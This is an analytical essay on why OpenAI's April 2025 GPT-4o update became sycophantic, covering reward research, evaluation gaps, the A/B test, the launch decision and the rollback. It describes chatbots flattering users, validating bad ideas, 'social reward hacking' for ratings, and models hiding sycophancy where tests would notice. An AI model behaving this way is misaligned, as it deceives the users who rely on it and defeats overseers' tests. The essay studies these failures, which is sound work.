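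*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later measured the bias in human preferences more carefully, using 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones. The two groups did not differ in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem or suggested indirect action such as coping exercises. These results fit the April complaints about over-the-top validation quite well.

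Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor agreement. They took questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that went along with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of replies, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the rest. A reward signal can therefore make a model more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority, and an average over all questions could hide that increase in sycophancy.

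Agreeing with users can be appropriate, because they are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues allowed for this by judging whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In three datasets, they compared how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one with how often it was the less agreeable one. The rates differed by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and agreement was often appropriate in the datasets with the largest gaps. The researchers concluded that this weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

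However, one of the three datasets comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, and it is probably the most like ChatGPT's own ratings. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in this dataset. It was −2.3 points in a dataset that samples people from five countries to study their differing values. This comparison covers only one category of claim, and the datasets differ in many ways, but it suggests that who rates the answers and how a company asks for ratings matter a good deal.

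People may also fail to notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 beginners in machine learning fix two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. The participants did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. The study is small and could easily have missed a modest gap in ratings. Still, it exposes a weakness in OpenAI's reasoning about the thumbs-down. The lack of a thumbs-down doesn't mean the answer was good, even if a thumbs-down may well mean something went wrong. The same weakness would affect the A/B test, where OpenAI counted thumbs again.

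### What happened when Meta added a ratings reward

Most of this research examines preferences, reward models or simulated users. Meta's experiment is the closest to OpenAI's case, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight of the Love reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Every version also gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

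The researchers tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. Compared with the version that had no Love reward, a weight of 0.1 raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness scores by 4%. A weight of 0.3 raised hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness scores by 16%. Helpfulness fell because the Love reward competed with it, even though the researchers had not lowered its weight. OpenAI believed that a competing signal had weakened its primary reward signal in the same way.

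The two models that Han and colleagues trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. People often leave hearts as they sign off, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training raised the share of answers containing the word from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. HH apparently had the opposite fault, as OpenAI's own testers found it too eager to keep the conversation going. Such habits probably depend on when and why people press a particular button, so Meta's result can't confirm that thumbs ratings caused the specific behaviour seen in April. The researchers also didn't measure flattery or agreement with false claims.

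Meta's data also raise a doubt about OpenAI's first explanation, that the problem was short-term feedback. Han and colleagues found that a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, and it covers too short a period to show long-term effects. But if a company judges long-term satisfaction by whether people come back, it may reward much the same answers as thumbs-up ratings do.

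### Sycophancy that was there before the ratings

Some recent evidence suggests a cause other than human approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase from any stage after supervised fine-tuning was in OLMo 3, whose tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final round of reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check.

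This finding doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation. Yang and colleagues studied where sycophancy begins and did not add a reward based on users' ratings to any model, whereas OpenAI had to explain why one version was so much worse than the one before. The finding also fits the theory fairly well, because in Shapira and colleagues' formula, training can make a habit more common only if the model already shows it some of the time.

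In light of the study, ratings may explain only why the April version was worse than its predecessor, not why ChatGPT flattered people in the first place. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates also covered the late-March version, and if the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused sycophancy in March. The study also gives more reason to suspect the fresher data. If a model can learn sycophancy by imitating examples, new examples could have added to it, but OpenAI didn't disclose what the fresher data contained or which stage of training used it.

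### What OpenAI did not show

The research makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but the company published almost no evidence of its own for it. Neither post gives the weight of the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell whether it made up a twentieth of the total or half. OpenAI also did not identify its primary reward signal or explain why that signal limited sycophancy. If that signal came from a model trained on human comparisons, like the one Sharma and colleagues tested, it may have had some bias towards agreement too.

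The posts also contain no sycophancy score for the withdrawn model. In them, OpenAI wrote that the update made ChatGPT "noticeably more sycophantic" but did not say how much worse it was than the March version.

Most importantly, OpenAI reported no ablation, an experiment in which researchers retrain a model with one change removed and see whether the fault disappears. This is almost literally NASA's counterfactual test for a cause. Removing the three named changes one at a time would take three training runs. Testing every combination would take eight versions, including one with all the changes and one with none, and OpenAI's "among others" means that it made more than three changes. Mowshowitz complained in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that the company had combined so many changes at once and had given no information about the other techniques it used.

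The claim that the changes did harm only in combination is especially weak without an ablation. It seems to rest on each change having looked beneficial by itself. But OpenAI admitted that it had no deployment tests for sycophancy at the time, so a change could have looked beneficial while making the model much more sycophantic. In the invented example, a single team that moved 0.4 of the weight to ratings would also have reported good results if it had tested only science and coding. The thumbs reward may have been enough to cause the sycophancy without the memory or data changes, as the account in the Times suggests.

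In OpenAI's defense, it published its second post three days after the rollback finished, which was too soon to expect a full set of retraining experiments, and it clearly labelled its explanation as an early assessment. A hedged account within the week was more useful to the public than silence until the experiments were done. Under NASA's rules, the ratings reward would likely qualify as a "probable" cause, though only one among several.

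The reply explains the missing ablation better than the missing scores. Han and colleagues used 256 high-end chips for one or two days to run one round of this kind of training on a 70-billion-parameter model. OpenAI hasn't said what an update to GPT-4o requires, but several runs plus careful testing could easily take more than a week. Scoring existing models would have been far quicker. Sharma and colleagues had released their sycophancy tests in 2023, and OpenAI could have run them on both the March and April versions. It could also have scored the rejected candidates for the update, which would have been a rough ablation without retraining. The teams in the war room may have done something like this when they examined HH's ingredients. If so, the figures aren't in either post or in the Times report.

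Lack of time also becomes a weaker excuse as the months pass. The Georgetown technologists complained about missing details almost three months after the second post. OpenAI could measure sycophancy by about then, since it used sycophancy scores in training GPT-5, which it released in August. In 2026 it published a much better-documented account of why its models kept mentioning goblins.

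## The testing explanation: why the checks passed the model

OpenAI tests every update before release, which can catch a fault in training before it reaches the public. In its 2 May post, the company reviewed those tests and explained why they had missed the sycophancy. This explanation is better supported than the one about training, because OpenAI didn't need retraining experiments to know what it had and hadn't measured.

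### Tests that looked for other faults

OpenAI said its offline evaluations, especially those for behaviour, "generally looked good". It published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how many results, if any, looked bad. Three months later, technologists at Georgetown Law pointed out that the company had not disclosed which benchmarks it uses to decide on releases, and asked what score a model has to reach.

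OpenAI concluded that these evaluations weren't broad or deep enough. A fixed test can reveal a fault only if some of its prompts provoke the fault and the scoring counts it against the model. Mathematics problems don't provoke flattery, and their scoring doesn't penalize it. A test of the model's personality might provoke flattery, but graders looking for warmth could still give it good marks.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy itself. OpenAI wrote that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and that it was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, a chatbot's habit of echoing the user, but none of that research had become part of the release process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had also started work on sycophancy tests but had not finished it.

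The safety evaluations could have stopped the launch, but they mostly deal with malicious users who want something dangerous, and a model presumably passes by refusing. The users at risk in April had asked for nothing forbidden, and any harm would probably fall on them. OpenAI's tests of high-stakes answers come closer to covering this risk, since they include questions about suicide and health. But a user who announces that they have stopped their medication is looking for approval rather than asking a question, and a test set made of questions could easily leave such messages out.

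OpenAI also had some tests for deception, and telling someone that a hopeless business plan is genius is arguably a mild form of deception. But the company used those tests mainly to track progress, so a poor score probably would not have delayed the release.

Georgetown Law's technologists partly blame reductions in safety staff and testing. They cite reports that nearly half of OpenAI's researchers on the safety of very advanced AI left in the months after May 2024, and a Financial Times report of 10 April 2025 that the company had sharply reduced the time and resources for safety testing. Five days later, OpenAI dropped "mass manipulation" from the risks it checks before release. The timing is suggestive, but the release process had no sycophancy test for these changes to remove. More time with the same tests would have given the same results, but more staff might have finished the sycophancy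 tests sooner.

### Why a bigger A/B test would not have helped

Users in the A/B test saw the flattery and liked it. HH stood out among the handful of versions OpenAI tried. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

As a hypothetical example, suppose users' average rating of a version equals its helpfulness plus 0.2 times its flattery.

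| Version | Helpfulness | Flattery | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 72 |
| B | 68 | 30 | 68 + 0.2 × 30 = 74 |

Version B gets the higher rating, although it is less helpful. Its 20 extra points of flattery add 4 to the rating, which more than offsets its 2-point deficit in helpfulness. If flattery had a weight of only 0.1, the two would tie at 71, and at any lower weight A would rate higher.

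Testing more people makes the company more certain of the wrong answer. If individual ratings vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 points, B comes out ahead about 76% of the time with 100 people per version, and about 99% of the time with 1,000.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that training had rewarded. If users overrate flattery, the reward and the test share that error, so a model that learned to exploit it in training will also do well in the test. Return visits might have revealed the problem if people had tired of the flattery, but HH did better on that measure too.

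The test users liked HH, but many people complained about it within days. One likely reason for the difference is that an A/B test reports averages, and an average can rise while a minority hates the change. The worst cases are even harder to detect in an average when the people affected are pleased. For example, the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement in the experiment by Williams and colleagues would have slightly raised the model's score in an A/B test.

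Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much its test rewarded flattery, but some recent evidence suggests that the bonus for flattery matters less than the penalty for candour. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four system prompts. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, one to be gently agreeable, and one to agree even at the expense of the facts, while the fourth gave no special instructions. When a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer in an automated test, the model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree even at the expense of the facts.

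Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Unlike in the invented example, they rated the most agreeable version about the same as the ordinary one. A company relying on ratings could therefore have replaced the ordinary version with the most agreeable one, which was right less than a tenth of the time under pressure, and its users' ratings might hardly have changed. With only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed small differences that a test on ChatGPT's scale would detect.

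### Does A/B testing select for retention?

A/B tests may also shape a model over many releases, even if no engineer intends the result. According to an argument that circulated online in late 2025, every update changes a model in unintended ways, and the company releases only the updates that raise its metrics. If those metrics mostly reflect how much people use the product and whether they return, the company will keep the changes that bring people back. Real improvements do that, but they are hard to make, and agreeing with users or ending every answer with another question may be an easier way. The process resembles evolution, or a slow kind of reinforcement learning in which an update gets a reward of 1 if the company releases it and 0 if not.

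The premise about metrics fits OpenAI reasonably well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important metric for ChatGPT.

But the argument's author concedes that the selection is weak. A decision to release or not carries at most one bit of information, so the five major updates to GPT-4o would have supplied about five bits. Picking the best of several candidates supplies more, but a choice among eight still gives only three bits. Reinforcement learning scores answers to a large number of prompts for every update. The author therefore doubted that A/B testing had done much to shape chatbots so far, and worried more about the future. In April the test helped OpenAI choose a version that was probably already sycophantic from training.

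### What a sycophancy test might have found

One more test might not have prevented the episode. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, posted the week after OpenAI's second explanation, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler agreed that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", but he also asked what those tests would have shown.

Two public sets of sycophancy tests existed, but neither closely matches the April behaviour. Anthropic published the older set in 2022. In its questions on philosophy, politics and language research, the user states a view and the test records whether the model's answer matches it. This measures agreement with the user's opinions, not whether the model would call a plan for a soggy cereal cafe promising.

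The other set, which Sharma and colleagues released in 2023, has three parts. One checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, and another checks whether it backs down when the user asks if it is sure. In the third, the user asks for feedback on a piece of work, and the test compares the model's responses when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. This part is the closest to what people posted in April, but it measures how much the feedback changes with the user's claims, so a model that called everybody's work genius would pass.

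Later research supports the view that no single test is enough. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. All the base models already deferred to claims in the prompt. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every post-trained version. Testing for one of these habits therefore gives little information about the other, and neither test measures flattery.

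A model may also learn to avoid sycophancy only where a test would catch it. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Adler's warning that training against sycophancy might instead teach a model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious".

Still, a crude test could have been useful. When Naveed and Fain ran Anthropic's 2022 questions about language research, their most agreeable version sided with the user 89.5% of the time, the ordinary version 71.7% and the accurate version 54.8%. So the test can detect a model that has become much more agreeable in general, at least when a system prompt causes the change.

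Outside OpenAI, *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (February 2025) had already counted how often four chatbots validated users. It found validation in more than half of each chatbot's messages, including GPT-4o's. OpenAI could have made the same count for its March and April versions and compared the two. The company would then have had to decide how much validation was too much, which is difficult when chatbots validate users so often.

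### What OpenAI knew before the update

OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy at least ten weeks before the update. The Model Spec of 12 February (OpenAI, 2025) included the rule and worked examples. In one, a user shares a short definition of the US electoral college and adds that it seems "kind of bad". OpenAI marks a reply that calls the definition great as sycophantic, and a reply that agrees with the complaint without suggesting improvements as "not constructive". Each example has a prompt, a good answer and at least one bad answer, so it already contains most of what a test needs.

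The company had even begun to turn the document into tests. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), posted the same day, says OpenAI was gathering difficult prompts to check how well its models followed each principle, and it made those prompts public. If they covered sycophancy, as the word "each" implies, OpenAI had some test material in February. Either that material was never used in the release process or there was too little of it to make a difference.

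Some OpenAI researchers also knew about the danger of training on approval. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI and MIT staff, described "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot exploits people's social instincts to get better ratings, for example by sycophancy or mirroring. It cited experiments by Williams and colleagues with simulated thumbs-up ratings. The paper appeared on 4 April 2025, three weeks before OpenAI released a model trained on thumbs-up ratings from real users.

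Phang and colleagues had also written 25 automatic classifiers, some of which detect chatbot habits such as mirroring or using pet names, and run them on almost 400,000 conversations from October and November 2024. OpenAI could have run these on the conversations in its A/B test, but they might not have revealed much. The mirroring classifier runs only after a broader one has found signs of something like loneliness or dependence, so it would probably have skipped the conversation about the soggy cereal cafe.

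The paper covers one half of OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects its users' emotional wellbeing. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published a month before the update, reports the other half, a trial with 981 people. The researchers asked participants to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice styles, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Participants spent 5.32 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user spent almost 28.

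Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and dependent people were at the start. But they didn't assign anyone to heavy or light use, so the chatbot may not have been the cause, and the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. The result was still a good reason not to treat frequent use as proof that a model is good for people. A month later, more frequent use was one of the results in HH's favour.

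In August 2024, eight months before the rollback, OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card*, its report on the model's safety testing. The report describes early testers who talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, with lines such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but promised to study emotional reliance further. It also noted that a model that remembers details about its users could encourage dependence.

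Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the debate inside OpenAI to 2020, when staff argued over Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends that ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, found that the underlying model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told the reporters that some harm from chatbots designed to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, weeks before the update, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

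In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) assembled a timeline of who knew what about emotional use of ChatGPT, and when. They relied on public sources, so the timeline omits the Replika debate and the March emails. For the months before the update, they list the system card, late-2024 news stories about chatbot therapy and the March 2025 trial. The earliest report they found of psychosis linked to ChatGPT dates from May 2025, after the rollback.

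Dai and colleagues also analysed 137,154 posts from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy or companionship began to increase soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. They designed a monitoring method that raises an alert when a topic grows by more than chance would explain. When they applied it to the old posts, it flagged therapy on 29 October 2024, almost six months before the update.

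OpenAI wrote on 2 May that it had not seen as much deeply personal use a year earlier and that such use had not been a primary focus. Dai and colleagues point to Altman's August 2025 statement that the company had been closely tracking such use "for the past year or so". Both statements can be true, since a company may track a type of use without letting it affect a release.

### The hindsight objection

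Hindsight may partly explain why these warnings look damning together. In early 2025 OpenAI also had warnings about invented facts, jailbreaks, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it could not have a finished test for every predicted fault.

Dai and colleagues' alert illustrates the problem, because they chose its topic, therapy, in 2026, knowing that it had turned out to matter. Monitoring posts that expressed gratitude to ChatGPT would have raised an alert at a similar time, but they doubt anyone would have thought that alert important. When they used the topic definitions their method had learned by March 2023, it raised no alert. They make no claim about what OpenAI knew internally or should have done.

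Many of the older warnings also concerned different problems. Replika's users had grown attached to artificial companions, and the system card dealt largely with the effects of a humanlike voice. These warnings gave good reason to expect that some people would rely heavily on ChatGPT, but it takes hindsight to read them as predictions that a routine update would make it call bad ideas genius.

The objection is much weaker when applied to the missing sycophancy test. By April OpenAI had already forbidden sycophancy in writing, discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o and started work on a way to measure it. Then it added a reward based on users' ratings, and its own researchers had just described how a chatbot can use sycophancy to raise such ratings. Even before the complaints, OpenAI had better reason to test for sycophancy than for almost any other fault. The public tests have gaps, which is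 a reason to run several of them rather than none.

The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to establish as a cause in NASA's sense. A test would have prevented the release only if it had detected the change and people at OpenAI had then acted on the bad score. They were not required to act on bad scores even for hallucination. A sycophancy test would also not help with the next unwanted behavior.

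OpenAI also wrote that it had extensive tests for some parts of the Model Spec, such as privacy, disallowed content and which instructions take priority when they conflict, but needed more confidence in areas it had not yet covered. This uneven coverage is a better candidate for the root cause, because a process that tested every rule before release could have caught other faults too. OpenAI did not explain why the coverage was uneven, or why it had left its research on mirroring and emotional reliance out of the release process for so long.

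## The decision to launch despite the testers' doubts

One of OpenAI's checks produced a warning before the launch, when some of its own testers felt that something was wrong with the model, but the company released it anyway. By NASA's counterfactual test, this decision is the easiest cause to establish, because the update could not have flattered users if it had not been released. But the same is true of every bad release, so the decision explains little until one knows what the testers reported, who weighed their reports, and why users' approval counted for more.

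### Two accounts of one warning

In its 2 May post, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. Some testers did say that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users who tried the model liked it, and admitted a week later that this was "the wrong call".

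Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the Model Behavior team, which found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. The team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, but when the time came to decide, they write, "performance metrics won out over vibes".

In both accounts, testers had doubts, trial users liked the model, and the users' reaction decided the launch. The wording is also similar, as a member of Model Behavior told the reporters that HH felt off. According to OpenAI's post, the people who made the decision knew about the doubts, which rules out the most innocent explanation for the launch.

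The two accounts conflict mainly over whether anyone had identified the fault as sycophancy before the launch. A few explanations could reconcile them. OpenAI may have described the same complaint in vaguer words, since over-the-top validation is a matter of tone and style. Its sentence also covers only what testers flagged "as part of our internal hands-on testing", which might not include a discussion on Slack. Or the employees may remember the complaint as more specific than it was. They spoke to the reporters months later, when the problem was widely known as sycophancy. The article doesn't date the Slack channel, though its place in the story implies that it existed before the launch.

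OpenAI could easily settle this, because Slack records the creation time of each channel and the time of each message. If testers were writing about sycophancy there before 24 April, OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged it was accurate only in a narrow, procedural sense.

OpenAI wrote only that trial users liked the model, while the Times reported that they were also more likely to come back daily. OpenAI did not disclose how usage changed in this test or how much that influenced the decision to launch.

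### What the accounts rest on

OpenAI knows firsthand how it made the decision, and its admission of a mistake is credible because it was embarrassing. Its description of the testers' warning as slight is less reliable, because overruling a clear warning would make the company look worse.

The Times conducted its more than 40 interviews for an investigation covering several years. For this episode, Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the A/B result to four employees, the Slack channel to three, and the team's view that HH felt off to one. Some of these may be the same people. They cite no source for the sentence about metrics winning. Some interviewees spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs. Members of Model Behavior also had a reason to want it known that they had foreseen the problem. The newspaper sued OpenAI in December 2023 over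 the use of its articles, but that is a weak reason to doubt several employees on a point the company largely concedes.

OpenAI's reply in the article addresses engagement in general. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the reporters the company wants to help users "thrive and reach their goals". Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and was overseeing the update, described in an interview the rush to fix the problem afterwards. The article quotes neither on who approved HH or why.

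Later accounts are more definite than the evidence. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the Times investigation, says the team "warned against the release" and "management approved" it. *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, published by The Decoder in February 2026, says management "overrode those concerns". The Times didn't report that the team asked anyone to stop the launch, and it didn't identify who made the decision. Testers can say that a model feels off without recommending against its release, and nobody has shown whether the team recommended against this one in April.

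Internal documents could settle the question, but none about this decision seems to have become public, despite extensive litigation. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "personally" chose which ChatGPT features went into production, but gives no source for this. It relies on public material about the April update, such as OpenAI's first post. Later in June, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). Those records may well cover the launch of HH, but a subpoena does not make them public.

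In October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these states treat the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement. Courts have yet to test that claim about motive. Another case has already produced unsealed documents involving Turley, but *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) describes them as being about the threat to news publishers.

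### How return visits became a measure of success

Before ChatGPT, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI cared whether research demonstrations such as the image generator DALL-E impressed people, rather than how often people used its products. Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, joined in the summer of 2022 to help the company develop products that made money. Within months he was part of the team that released ChatGPT.

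In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told the reporters that this was "controversial at the time", and that colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. OpenAI then rapidly hired thousands of people, many from technology companies whose business depends on keeping users on a screen. By April 2025 Turley's team was judging ChatGPT partly by users' return rates.

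The Times doesn't give OpenAI's formula, but under a typical one, if 100 people use a product on Monday and 60 of them use it again on Tuesday, the daily return rate is 60%. Unlike thumbs-up ratings, this measure covers everyone, including the many people who never rate an answer. But it doesn't distinguish someone who comes back because ChatGPT fixed their code from someone who comes back because only ChatGPT agrees with them.

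Wong defended the measure by saying that returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is reasonable up to a point, since people do abandon tools that don't work, but the trial by Fang and colleagues had already given OpenAI a reason for doubt.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026, according to The Decoder, that GPT-4o was credited with large jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. Another version that brought people back more often may therefore have looked like a continuation of that success rather than a reason to ask what had changed.

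According to the same report, OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. If the company used this method in April, users' approval influenced the update at nearly every stage. It helped shape the model through these comparisons and the new thumbs reward, helped select HH from the candidates, and was then the deciding factor in the launch.

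None of this proves that return visits decided the launch. HH also did better on users' preferences, and the Times doesn't specify which metrics were decisive. OpenAI might still have launched a version that people liked more but didn't return to more often.

### Who decided, and under what rule?

OpenAI wrote "we decided to launch the model" without naming a person, a committee or even a job title. Engineers often leave names out of postmortems so that colleagues will speak freely, but a root-cause analysis still needs to identify the role, because the right fix depends on who made the decision. If the person who approved HH was also responsible for ChatGPT's growth, the arrangement would have had the same weakness as NASA's before the Columbia accident, when safety offices depended on the programmes they were supposed to check. If a separate group made the decision, the fault is probably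 somewhere else, perhaps in the information that group saw.

The post gives slightly more detail about the rule. OpenAI admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it already tracked. It framed the question as whether to withhold the update despite the good results, so launching was the default and the testers' doubts had to be strong enough to overturn it. NASA's contractor had carried the same burden of proof before the Challenger launch, though the stakes were very different.

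That burden is especially odd for a vibe check, which exists to catch what the other tests miss and so is useful only when it disagrees with them. If the company follows the A/B test whenever the two disagree, the testers can never change the outcome, and there is little reason to consult them. One decision doesn't show that OpenAI followed such a rule, and it may have held back other updates because of testers' concerns. But it gave no example of having done so, and its promise to let qualitative signals block a launch came only afterwards.

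OpenAI also presented the choice as launching or withholding the update, but it could have extended the A/B test while it looked into the testers' doubts, or released another of the handful of candidates that had scored well. The late-March version was still running, so a delay wouldn't have interrupted the service. The company didn't say whether anyone proposed these options.

Neither account mentions a deadline, so there is no direct evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company rushed GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, moving it to the day before a rival release by Google and cutting months of necessary testing to one week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The complaint relies on press reports for much of its account of that launch. Even if the allegations are true, they concern a major launch timed to beat a competitor,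 whereas OpenAI regarded the April update as routine.

OpenAI wrote that it had expected "a fairly subtle update", which may be the best available explanation for why the testers' doubts had so little influence. Managers who thought they were approving a small change would not have expected much harm from being wrong, and a feeling that something was off would have seemed a poor reason to delay it. But this doesn't explain why the company expected a small change when people who had spent a long time with the model were already reporting that its manner had changed.

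### Is vague unease a good enough reason to stop a release?

A serious defence of the decision is that a company would release very little if it stopped whenever an expert felt uneasy. Testers who talk to every new model will often feel that something is off, and they may be wrong most of the time.

Invented numbers help to test this. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 updates have a serious fault in behaviour, and that testers raise doubts about 80 of those and 270 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 350 updates that worry the testers, 80 are faulty, or 23%, so more than three quarters of their alarms are false.

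Suppose that 90% of sound updates do well in the A/B test. How reassuring a good result is then depends on whether users dislike the fault or enjoy it.

| Type of fault | Faulty updates that do well in the A/B test | Chance of a fault after doubts and a good A/B result | Hold back if a bad launch costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users dislike it | 30% | 9% | 10.1 times a needless delay |
| Users enjoy it | 90% | 23% | 3.4 times a needless delay |

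The last column compares the two possible mistakes, delaying a sound update and launching a faulty one. In the first row, 243 sound updates and 24 faulty ones reach this point, so holding them all back prevents 24 bad launches but causes 243 needless delays. That is worth doing if each bad launch does more harm than 243 ÷ 24, or about ten, needless delays. In the second row there are 72 faulty updates, and the threshold falls to 3.4.

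A good A/B result is a reason to discount the testers' doubts if the suspected fault is one that users dislike, such as slow or confusing answers. If users enjoy the fault, the chance that it exists stays at 23% despite the good result.

The conflict between the two accounts therefore matters for judging the decision. If the testers reported only that HH felt slightly off, the fault could have been of either kind, and OpenAI had some reason to trust its users. If they reported that HH validated people too much, a good A/B result was to be expected and didn't answer their objection. OpenAI's own version, that the tone and style had changed, falls somewhere in between. It is vague, but such a change can win users over without improving the answers.

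The harm from each mistake is harder to estimate. A needless delay would have made users wait longer for better memory and better help with science. A bad launch reached everyone who used ChatGPT, including people who relied on it in a crisis, though OpenAI withdrew the model within days. The bad launch probably did more than 3.4 times as much harm as a needless delay would have, and it may have done more than ten times as much, but this is a judgement because nobody has measured either harm.

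The testers' job was to compare the model with the Model Spec, which had forbidden flattery since February. This makes taste a weaker defence against a complaint about sycophancy than against, say, a tester's dislike of exclamation marks. On matters of taste, OpenAI would have good reason to favour its users. Model designers spend their working days with chatbots and may tire of a warmth that other people appreciate. OpenAI wrote that it builds its models "for our users", and a company that always preferred its experts' taste to its customers' could become patronising.

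OpenAI could have supported either defence by disclosing how often testers had doubted earlier updates and how many of those doubts proved unfounded. The decision to discount the testers in April would look much more reasonable if they had complained about every update since May 2024, and much worse if this was the first time they had set up a channel to discuss a single fault.

Even if the testers had often raised false alarms, OpenAI would not have been justified in doing nothing, because a doubt too vague to cancel a launch can still be a good reason to investigate. A manager could have asked the testers what exactly bothered them and given them a day to collect examples. Users found many examples within a weekend of HH's release.

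## What the rollback removed and what it left in place

By Sunday 27 April, when users' examples were all over social media, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Its prompt edit and its rollback both mainly stopped the harm from continuing rather than removing the cause, though the rollback went a good deal further. If the cause remains, a later model produced by the same process may fail in the same way.

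### The prompt edit and the rollback

Willison's comparison of the old and new system prompts shows that OpenAI changed little text. The company replaced an instruction to adapt "to the user's tone and preference" as a conversation went on with one to "engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and keep to "grounded honesty".

Naveed and Fain's experiment with system prompts showed that instructions like these can have a large effect. But an instruction only counteracts a tendency that is still in the model's weights. OpenAI described the edit as a way "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly" and didn't publish any measurement of how much it helped.

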